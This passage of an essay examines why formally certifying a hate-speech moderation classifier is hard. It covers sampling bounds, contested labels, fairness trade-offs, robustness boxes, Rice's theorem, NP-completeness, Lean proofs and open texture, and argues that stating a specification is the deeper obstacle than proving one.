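Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, gives δ = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). With 1,000 posts this is √(3.69 / 2,000), or about 0.043. So if a classifier agrees with the labels on 97 per cent of the sample, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that it agrees with them on at least 92.7 per cent of all posts. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, the auditor needs four times as many posts to halve it, and about 18,400 to reduce it to one point. Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for any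 error rate. At about 97 per cent agreement, the normal approximation gives a margin of about one point with 1,000 posts.

An auditor can build the margin into the test. In one of the settings that Luck and colleagues propose, *n* is 10,000 and δ is 0.02. If the tolerance is 5 per cent, the auditor passes any model with an observed error of up to 7 per cent. The chance of failing a model whose true error is 5 per cent or less is then at most one in a thousand, as is the chance of passing one whose true error exceeds 9 per cent.

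Rare categories need much larger samples. If one post in a hundred is hateful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten hateful posts, and Hoeffding's margin for the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches is 43 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 4.3 points would take about 100,000 posts. An auditor could save effort by sampling more heavily from posts that users have reported, but would then have to correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

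These are ordinary statistical problems, and money solves most of them, but contested labels are a different problem. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the labels on 30 of 1,000 posts, which makes it 97 per cent accurate, and a second, equally qualified panel would have reversed 80 of the labels. If the classifier matched the first panel on all 80, it makes 110 errors by the second panel's labels, and its accuracy drops to 89 per cent. If all 30 of its original errors were among the contested posts, it makes 50 errors by the second panel's labels and is 95 per cent accurate. The choice of panel can therefore change the certified figure by up to eight points.

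A sample of a million posts would nearly eliminate the sampling error but leave those eight points unchanged. The auditor would only know more precisely how often the classifier agrees with the first panel. Cryptography cannot help either, because each panel's labels would give a valid proof of a different number. How often qualified people disagree about real posts is an empirical question, but any disagreement limits what the certified number can mean.

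Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) note in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that nobody can directly certify how a model will do on unseen data, because the distribution of that data is unknown, and that test sets can contain errors. Instead of relying on a test set, they nudge the weights repeatedly in small random steps and record how much the training loss rises each time. Models whose loss stays nearly flat tend to do better on new data. Proving this measurement for VGG-11, an image classifier, took 89 minutes, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours to prove every step of its training.

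This method needs no test labels, but it still depends on training labels, because the training loss compares the classifier's output with them. If we reverse every training label for a classifier with two verdicts, and also reverse the sign of its output, the loss responds to nudges exactly as before, so the reversed classifier earns the same certificate. Tan and colleagues assume that the training set has been authenticated, and they exclude forged data from their threat model. That is reasonable for their purpose, but authenticated labels can still be wrong.

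### Proofs about learning

Accuracy alone can be hard to interpret. If a classifier is wrong 15 per cent of the time, a client may not know whether that is poor work or the best anyone could do. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) formalised this problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. In their setting, a client pays a company to train a model and wants to check the result with less data than retraining would take. The researchers note that proving the company ran the training correctly would not be enough, even with good data, because faithful training can still produce a bad model.

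Their definition starts from a distribution *D* over pairs (*x*, *ℓ*) of inputs and labels. The loss of a model *h* is the probability that it gets a random pair wrong:

*L*(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *ℓ*].

The company has to convince the client that *L*(*h*) is at most ε above the lowest loss achieved by any model in an agreed class. If the class contains a perfect model, the client can check this alone by drawing a sample whose size is proportional to 1/ε² and counting errors. Otherwise, the client can still estimate *L*(*h*), but not the lowest achievable loss, because that would require searching the whole class. An untrusted company can help by supplying evidence that no model in the class does much better than *h*.

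How useful that help is depends on the class. For one class, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the client needs far fewer examples to verify a model than to learn one. For another, the company must request labels for inputs it chooses, while the client can check the result with random examples alone, which are often easier to get. They also construct a class for which verifying takes nearly as many examples as learning.

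When annotators disagree, this definition favours the majority. Suppose 60 of every 100 annotators would call a certain post hateful, and each draw from *D* pairs a post with the verdict of one random annotator. A classifier that removes the post is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and one that keeps it is wrong 60 per cent of the time. If the class contains a classifier that agrees with the majority on every post, that classifier therefore has the lowest loss. A proof that a model is nearly optimal then shows that it nearly matches the majority of whichever annotators supplied the labels. The verdicts of the other 40 annotators count only as unavoidable error, though those annotators may be the ones who belong to the community in question.

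Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, reduce the verifier's work much further by adding a competing prover and assuming, as Verde does, that at least one of the two is honest. The verifier must choose whichever of two models is closer to the truth. In the simplest version, it draws some inputs and asks both provers for the models' outputs and the true answers. If the provers disagree, the verifier checks one of the disputed values itself and from then on relies on the prover that was right. It therefore looks up at most one true answer. A more elaborate version draws only inputs on which the two models differ, since the rest cannot affect the comparison. For simple right-or-wrong errors on uniformly distributed inputs, it finds a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. However, the provers may need exponential time in general.

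The motivating example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. Each true answer requires an expensive laboratory experiment, so it matters that the protocol needs only one. An experiment can also show that a prover lied. Suppose instead that a platform and a civil-rights group back different classifiers, which disagree about a post in which someone reclaims a slur. Both sides may be honestly reporting what they believe the answer is. The protocol has the verifier look up the true verdict, but no experiment can supply it, so the verifier would have to ask a person or a board. Whichever side that authority contradicted would then lose credibility on every other post too, without having lied. Canetti and colleagues have to assume a ground-truth function, and their guarantee is only as meaningful as that function.

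### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

An author whose post was removed may suspect that the classifier is harder on people like them. Three common ways of making this precise are:

- **Demographic parity.** The classifier removes the same share of each group's posts.
- **Equal error rates.** It catches the same share of each group's hateful posts (the true-positive rate) and wrongly removes the same share of each group's harmless posts (the false-positive rate).
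- **Equal precision.** Of the posts it removes, the same share are hateful in each group.

A platform could prove any of these about a committed classifier. Luck and colleagues' predicate for demographic parity requires that the share of each group receiving a given verdict differ by at most *t*. The auditor has to know which group each author belongs to, and platforms often do not have that information.

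In a hypothetical example, a classifier checks 1,000 reported posts from each of two groups. Half of group A's posts and a fifth of group B's are labelled hateful. The classifier's error rates are the same for both groups, with a true-positive rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 500 | 200 |
| Hateful posts removed | 400 | 160 |
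| Harmless posts removed | 50 | 80 |
| All posts removed | 450 | 240 |
| Precision | 89% | 67% |

Of the posts the classifier removes, one in nine of group A's is harmless, compared with one in three of group B's, so its precision is not equal across the groups. It also fails demographic parity, since it removes 45 per cent of A's posts and 24 per cent of B's.

Adjusting the classifier to remove one disparity creates another. To bring group B's precision up to 89 per cent while still catching 160 hateful posts, the platform would have to cut wrongful removals from 80 to 20. Group B's false-positive rate would then be 2.5 per cent, a quarter of group A's, and harmless posters in group A could complain. Reaching demographic parity by removing 450 posts from each group would mean removing at least 250 harmless posts from group B, because only 200 of its posts are hateful.

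The conflict follows from the definitions. Let *p* be the share of a group's posts that are hateful, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If *T* and *F* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, precision must differ, unless the classifier never removes a harmless post or never catches a hateful one. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived this conflict for predictions of reoffending. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for numerical scores, which can satisfy three similar conditions together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. Both papers addressed a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Its critics had compared error rates, its maker had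 compared precision, and both sides' calculations were roughly correct.

A valid proof of equal error rates would not show that the platform had chosen the right criterion, which is the difficulty Wing's remarks on fairness raised. People with different stakes have reason to prefer different criteria. Someone who posts harmlessly cares about the false-positive rate, someone whose post has just been removed may care more about precision, and the targets of hateful posts want a high true-positive rate. The flexible score in *zkLLMPoT*, the difference in loss between two groups' texts, is another criterion, and the auditor has to choose that one too.

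Two of the three criteria also depend on the labels. Suppose 60 of group B's 200 "hateful" posts use a reclaimed slur, the classifier removed all 60, and a panel drawn from group B would label them harmless. Under the panel's labels, only 140 posts are hateful, and the classifier caught 100 of them, or 71 per cent. It wrongly removed 140 of the 860 harmless posts, or 16 per cent. Precision falls to 42 per cent. The same classifier, with the same weights and verdicts, has equal error rates under the original labels but is biased against group B under the panel's.

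The definition of demographic parity does not use labels. In that respect it is a complete specification, and people could check it without agreeing on how to label any post. However, a platform could satisfy it by removing 30 per cent of each group's posts at random.

### Robustness to rewording

People who want to get a slur past a filter often misspell it. A platform might therefore want to prove that small edits to a post do not change its classifier's output. For images, engineers can certify something like this by letting every pixel vary slightly and proving that the classification stays the same. Text is harder because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot be varied by a small numerical amount.

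In the usual approach, a language model first converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. A smaller network then classifies the embedding. To certify a sentence, the engineer defines a box around its embedding by allowing each number to vary by up to ε, and proves that the classifier assigns the same label to every point inside the box.

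A toy classifier describes each post by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and removes the post when 2*a* − *b* is positive. A post at (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.7. If each number can change by at most ε = 0.1, then *a* is at least 0.5 and *b* is at most 0.6, so the score is at least 0.4. This one calculation certifies the decision for all the infinitely many points in that box. If ε is 0.3, the score could fall to −0.2 and the certificate fails. For a network with several layers, one kind of verifier computes such ranges layer by layer. The ranges become wider than they should be, so the verifier may fail to certify a box that is safe. Other verifiers solve the problem exactly but take longer.

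Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, asked whether such boxes contain any sentences. They used two datasets. One contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, which proposed laws would require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries. They generated variants of each sentence by adding typing errors, repeating or reordering words and, for the medical queries, having a language model rephrase the sentence. They then counted how many variants fell inside the boxes. The table gives their results for a network without special training, all obtained with the same verifier.

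| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: certified | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical queries: certified | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box with ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Box with ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box fitted to the sentence's own variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

With the smallest boxes, the verifier certified nearly 98 per cent of the medical queries, but the certified region contained only 10 of the 11,209 variants. Casadio and colleagues call results of this kind "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Larger boxes contain far more variants but are much harder to certify. Fitting the boxes to actual variants helps, as does training the network to resist changes within them. With both methods and a stronger verifier, they certified 88 per cent of the fitted boxes for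 medical queries. This is progress, although the boxes still contain less than a third of the variants, and the certified network is very small and relies on an embedding model whose behaviour the proof does not verify.

A box can also contain sentences that should be classified differently. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message whose writer says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?" One of the results asked whether the listener enjoys conversation instead of whether the listener is human. If its embedding falls inside a certified box, the verifier has proved that the classifier will misclassify it. Engineers cannot easily look for such cases, because most points in a box correspond to no sentence, and nobody can list the sentences that correspond to the rest.

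They would also need to know which sentences count as having the same meaning. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that similarity of meaning can be subjective and depend on context, as their own choices show. They added "not" to some of the robot questions, since "are you not a chatbot?" still asks about the same thing, but left the medical queries without it because it might change the right label. For hate speech, a "not" can turn an insult into a defence. Some methods avoid boxes by certifying that the verdict stays the same under any substitution from a fixed list of similar words, but somebody has to write the list. A dictionary might pair a slur with the neutral name for the same group, even though the use of the slur may be the only reason to remove a post.

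Suppose all of these problems were solved and a certificate could cover exactly the sentences that mean the same as a given one. A classifier that takes only text as input would still have to treat a performer who uses a slur with pride and a stranger who types the identical sentence as abuse alike, because their posts have the same embedding. If the performer appealed a removal, the platform could prove that its classifier would have removed the post however it was phrased, but that proof would come close to confirming the performer's complaint.

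## Proving a property and stating it are different problems

A stronger verifier helped Casadio and colleagues certify more of their boxes, but it could not determine which sentences mean the same thing. People who doubt that AI systems can be certified often cite two results from computer science: that most interesting questions about programs are undecidable, and that questions about neural networks are intractable. Both results are about proving a property that somebody has already stated, so even if engineers found a way round them, they would still have no definition of hate speech.

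### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose an engineer had a checker that could decide, for any program, whether it returns "keep" for every post. The engineer could then find out whether any program *a* ever finishes when it runs on an input *i*:

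1. Write a new program *t* that receives a post, runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result and then returns "keep".
2. If *a* finishes on *i*, *t* keeps every post. If *a* runs for ever, *t* never returns anything.
3. Run the checker on *t*. A "yes" means that *a* finishes on *i*, and a "no" means that it does not.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist. The argument works for other properties if the engineer changes what *t* does after running *a*.

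The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the seL4 kernel. A moderation classifier is also much easier to analyze than an arbitrary program, because it performs a fixed number of operations and stops. If it accepts posts of up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible posts, and a computer could in principle try them all. Any requirement that a machine can check post by post is therefore decidable for this classifier, although trying every post would take far too long in practice.

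### The cost of checking a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined how hard it is to prove properties of networks built from ReLUs, the nodes that replace negative numbers with zero. The task is to determine whether a given network has any input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. If the lists describe forbidden behaviour, proving that no such input exists certifies that the network never behaves that way.

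They argued that this problem is NP-complete. That means anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast general method for finding solutions would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃". The network writes true as 1 and false as 0, computes "not *x*" as 1 − *x*, and computes each clause from its three terms *q* as

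1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)).

If *x*₁ and *x*₃ are 0 and *x*₂ is 1, all three terms are 0, so the clause is 0. If all three variables are 1, the terms add up to 2, but the clause is still 1. A last node adds up the clauses. With *n* clauses, it can reach *n* only if some choice of values satisfies them all, so a fast verifier for networks would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

The published proof contained an error. A network can take 0.5 as an input as well as 0 or 1, so Katz and colleagues added a component meant to exclude the values in between. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that it allows every value from 0 to 1. They replaced it with max(0, ½ − *x*) + max(0, *x* − ½) − ½, which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. They showed that the result still holds, even for networks with one layer.

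Proving a property of a neural network is hard because of its ReLUs. Each one either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once that choice is fixed for every ReLU, only linear inequalities remain, which computers solve quickly. But 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, but that describes only the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because their solver could ignore many of the nodes.

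One property they tested applies when another aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 or more. The network's score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1,500 (low scores favour an advisory). An aviation engineer can read these four inequalities and say whether they are sensible, but checking them took a new algorithm. Nobody has written equivalent inequalities for hate speech, so a moderation platform would have to state the property before it could try to prove it.

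### An impossibility theorem for alignment

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) combines these results into a general claim about alignment, which roughly means that an AI system does what people want. Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound (never passes a misaligned system), complete (never fails an aligned one) and tractable (runs in a reasonable time) at once, although any two are possible together.

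Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem and NP-completeness. Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem does not apply to deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite precision, so for those models this part of the argument rests only on NP-completeness.

The other part is statistical. Agarwal's example is a classifier with one parameter θ between 0 and 1, which outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range cannot distinguish the aligned one from the misaligned one. Because a verifier can test only finitely many inputs, there is always some such pair it cannot distinguish.

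This seems right for an outsider who can only submit inputs and look at outputs, as a regulator might. It does not follow for a verifier that has the system itself, which is how Agarwal defines one, because such a verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's own experiment also uses a range calculation that certifies a whole box of inputs at once, rather than trying them one at a time. It certified 49 per cent of the intended region of a small network, a portion that contains infinitely many points. Agarwal's assumption that two systems can agree on every input in any finite set and still differ in alignment also fails when posts have limited length. The set of all possible posts is then finite, and two classifiers that agree on every post cannot differ in how well they moderate.

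Katz and colleagues had already shown the claim that holds up, that complete verification of large networks takes a lot of computation in the worst case. For hate speech, it matters more that Agarwal assumes someone has mathematically defined an objective that gives every system an alignment score, even if nobody can compute it. For a moderation classifier, that objective would have to include *y\**, the verdict the platform ought to have reached on each post. Agarwal mentions that today's evaluations can't be calibrated against a true objective because none is available, and that a verified specification has to represent the real requirement, but the theorems address neither point. Whether the theorems are correct does not affect what El-Mhamdi and colleagues say about hate speech.

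### What people still had to check in the Riemann proof

Mathematics in 2026 provides the clearest case of a property that was easy to state and extremely hard to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function, ζ, equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis in two lines of code. For every complex number *s*,

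if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof on four grounds in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Computers did nearly all the work for three of them: the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026) logged many of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and one checker processed the whole proof in under half an hour. For the remaining ground, that Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had read the statement.

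Those experts had earlier caught a slip in the formal statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause guide to the statement, recounts the episode from Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The version that David Loeffler first announced did not exclude *s* = 1, where ζ has no value. Every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version of ζ has an arbitrary one there. Two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the danger. The arbitrary value turned out to be about −0.977, so no harm was done. If it had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false, and anyone could have "refuted" the Riemann hypothesis by evaluating one number. Lean would have correctly accepted the refutation, because it would have been a valid proof that the formal statement was false.

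Five days after Alpöge's release, a colleague at Anthropic published a version of the proof that was more than 99 per cent shorter, at about 76,000 lines. According to Artificial Wasteland, the file containing the release's own statements was identical byte for byte, so people still had the same lines to read.

The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable example because Mathlib already contained the definitions it needs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives harder ones. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly written by AI, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have done so carefully. Even a two-line statement can be wrong. The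 post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Xena makes a point in the other direction: the best evidence that the classification is correctly stated is that the code proves it. A garbled statement is usually false, and then no proof of it will go through. This only helps against certain mistakes, since a statement can also be true and weaker than the one people wanted. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and by Xena's count the code for about 38 of the 290 that came with any does not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not said that it did.)

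Moderation lacks even this partial safeguard. A specification for a classifier states what the classifier must do, and an engineer can build a system to meet almost any consistent specification, including a fixed list of banned words. Proving that the system meets the specification is therefore no evidence that the list was a good idea.

Meanwhile, proving properties takes less and less effort and is becoming more reliable. AI agents have proved good at finding bugs in Lean's proof checker, which is worrying if everything depends on it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes the response, a new checker with a machine-checked proof that it is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close human supervision. The new checker can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Nothing similar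 exists for the question Buzzard and Ellenberg raised, because answering it means comparing a formula with what mathematicians have in mind. Mathematicians can at least settle that question among themselves, as they did when somebody pointed out the problem at 1 and nobody defended the old statement.

### Bugs in verified software

Verified software has much the same weak points. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems whose developers had supplied machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems run on several computers that must keep their data consistent while messages get lost or arrive twice, and programmers find them notoriously hard to get right. The researchers found 16 bugs:

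| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The stated guarantee allowed a request to take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could approve incorrect programs |
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many, so the proofs had prevented the bugs they were meant to prevent.

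Only two of the bugs count as specification errors, but that label is rather narrow. The shim bugs all came from a mismatch between the shim's actual behavior and the behavior assumed in proving the rest of the code. The developers of one system, for instance, had assumed that the network would deliver each message exactly once. Such an assumption is part of the statement being proved ("if the network behaves like this, the system behaves like that"), and nobody had made sure it was true. On this reading, 13 of the 16 bugs lay in what the developers had stated or assumed, and the other three in their tools. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three research prototypes are a small sample.

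Developers had fixed or confirmed nearly all the bugs by the time the study appeared. As with Smith's factoring program, nobody disputed which behaviour was wrong.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers want much more from formal methods than verified servers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that powerful AI systems should come with proofs of safety. In the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, describes the proposal's three components: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system safe according to both. In symbols this is *W*, *M* ⊨ φ, where *M* is the system, φ is the specification, and the world model *W* has the role that Wing gave to the description of the data.

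Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. The objections are of different kinds, and it helps to separate them.

One objection is that a model with even a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. This objection concerns proof, and developments in the last two years have weakened it more than the others. Besides the Riemann proof, Xena mentions a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic generated. AI systems may eventually prove something substantial about a large network. Still, the theorems that interest mathematicians may be unusually amenable to proof. A single input that breaks a rule is enough to show that a network can break it, but there may be no comparably short way to show that no such input exists. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is correct, some true statements of this kind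 have no short proof for an AI system to find.

Another objection is that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. This problem lies in the statement being proved, so better provers do not solve it. Smith's moonrise is an example of the same problem, and the mistaken network assumptions that Fonseca and colleagues found are a smaller one. Experiments can help, though, because observation eventually reveals which assumptions were wrong.

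Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. Most people would roughly agree that a safe molecule is one that doesn't make anyone ill. But we lack a model that connects a DNA sequence to its effects on a body, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that developing one would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That may be too pessimistic given how fast AI is advancing. Still, the obstacle is ignorance about biology, which research can reduce, whereas people can know all the facts about the use of a reclaimed slur and still disagree about whether it is hate speech.

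Defenders of provable safety reply that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design systems with verification in mind. This is a good answer to Rice's theorem and to NP-completeness. An engineer can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof, or build it from parts whose behaviour is easy to reason about. Amazon has done something like this for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the company modelled Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and then tested the production code against it. Some defenders also limit their ambition to infrastructure for which people can state fairly precisely what they want, such as software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secret keys.

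Designing a system to be verifiable does not supply a specification where people lack one, and it might lead them to choose a bad one. The easiest hate-speech filter to verify is a fixed list of banned words, which would remove the drag performer's post every time. A trained classifier that took account of who was speaking might treat the performer better, but its engineers would find it harder to state what it should do, and harder still to prove that it does so. A regulator that rewarded platforms for the strength of their proofs could therefore push them towards the word list.

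## Why some properties resist specification

A better specification of hate speech than a word list may be too long to write, or people may be unable to put it into words or agree on it. The term may also have no settled application to new cases. People discussing AI often conflate these explanations, though they have quite different implications for what engineers could do.

### Length

El-Mhamdi and colleagues define a formalised specification as a program that can judge any other program. They conjecture that many tasks need specifications of more than a million lines. They cite no source for this, but they point to the long documents that define web languages such as HTML and CSS.

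Taken literally, the definition is too strict. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, so even sorting would have no specification. The definition works better for a moderation classifier, which always stops and accepts only posts of limited length.

If every post has a right verdict, a specification for a hate-speech classifier certainly exists. A table listing the right verdict, "keep" or "remove", for each of the roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible posts would be one, and a classifier would meet it by agreeing with every entry. Nobody could store the table, but the complexity measure counts only the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, which may be much smaller than the table.

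Any existing classifier *M* also yields the specification "agree with *M* on every post", which *M* trivially meets. If *M* has 7 billion parameters of two bytes each, this specification takes up 14 gigabytes. The conjectured threshold of a million lines of code takes up 50 megabytes at 50 characters a line. The specification is therefore 280 times longer than the threshold, but computers handle files of that size every day.

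The conjecture that no short program produces the table of verdicts people want is plausible but would be very hard to prove. Most tables of verdicts have no short description, because there are vastly more tables than short programs. But the tables people care about are not typical, and some tables are easy to describe. For example, the table that reads "keep" in every row takes one line. A proof would have to cover the particular table people want, and there is no general method for finding the length of the shortest program that produces a given table.

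*The Alignment Trap* (2025) states as a theorem that a truly safe policy contains more incompressible information than any feasible neural network can set aside for safety rules. The proof sketch assumes that safety consists of a large number of independent, arbitrary rules, such as statutes and taboos. But rules about slurs have a lot in common, and someone who understands why one reclaimed word is acceptable can often guess whether another is. The paper also calculates that if exactly one yes-or-no function of *m* inputs is safe, safe functions make up a fraction 2^(−2^*m*) of the total. But an extremely rare function can still be easy to specify. The paper's example of a safe function always returns zero, which a programmer can write in a few seconds.

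*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a better, more careful argument. It proves a lower bound on how much information a specified reward function must carry about the true one for an agent pursuing it to be safe. The bound depends partly on how likely a capable agent is to achieve an outcome it aims for. But a developer can supply information through training examples as well as written rules. The theorem also assumes that there is a true reward function, the counterpart of *y\**, the verdict the platform ought to have reached.

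Length matters more when people must endorse a specification. Nobody can read 14 gigabytes of parameters and judge whether they capture hate speech. Even a million lines of ordinary code, at ten seconds a line, would take one person about 16 months of full-time reading. But people do endorse long documents they have not read in full. Committees write web standards in parts, for example, and engineers test browsers against each part. Length therefore makes a specification hard to write and slow to check, but it doesn't show that none exists, and it seems the weakest of the reasons for thinking hate speech cannot be specified.

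### Tacit knowledge

Polanyi remarked that we know more than we can tell, and one of his examples was recognising faces. Someone who picks out a friend in a crowd could not write down the rule they followed. Yet phones now recognise faces, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that machine learning can encode procedures that people find hard to describe. The limit Polanyi described therefore applies to what people can write down, and engineers can often get round it by collecting examples.

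Examples of faces are easier to check because whether a photograph shows a certain person doesn't depend on how anyone feels when looking at it. To check whether a speaker used a slur affectionately, an engineer mostly has to ask members of the community, who then use the same tacit judgement again. If they agree, that is good enough, since a model could learn their verdicts and people could endorse the result by trying it on new cases.

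### Open texture

All this assumes that the members of the community already know the answer, but in some cases there may not be one yet. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact settles whether the word applies. Waismann imagined finding a cat in the next room that later grew to a gigantic size, or that came back from the dead. Nothing that people have so far said or done with the word "cat" settles whether this would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

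Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can reduce with a more exact rule. They could agree, for instance, to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, they do not know where the next gap will appear. Shapiro and Roberts quote a dictionary's example, "mother", which looked precise until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child.

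Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, think that some words have fixed boundaries because they refer to kinds that exist in nature. Waismann had imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. A chemist today would check its atomic number. On this view, "gold" had a specification all along, and scientists found it. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they observe that people classify things for many purposes. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Hate speech is surely closer to the cook's kind of category, so there is little reason to expect a discovery that fixes its boundary.

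*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises a different objection, that Waismann seems to think people draw boundaries only by definition. If people can also draw them by practice, reacting to one case after another, a model might learn a boundary that nobody has defined, but only as far as the practice had gone.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a similar problem in ordinary rules. A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases". In the penumbra, the person classifying a case has to make a decision "which is not dictated to him". Logic cannot make that decision, because it applies only after someone has settled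 what the words cover. To prove formally that a robot gatekeeper enforces the park rule, someone would first have to specify whether roller skates are vehicles.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that the trouble extends to the core cases. He imagines local patriots who want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it may have nothing to do with the purpose of a rule against vehicles in the park. Fuller also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations, under which the police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the other man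 and still be faithful to the law.

Like the passenger's nap, the drag performer's post fits the wording of a rule but isn't what the rule is meant to prevent. A specification that mentions only words will get such cases wrong, but one that mentions the rule's purpose has to state it, and people may disagree on whether a rule against slurs exists to stop contempt or to spare readers from seeing the word.

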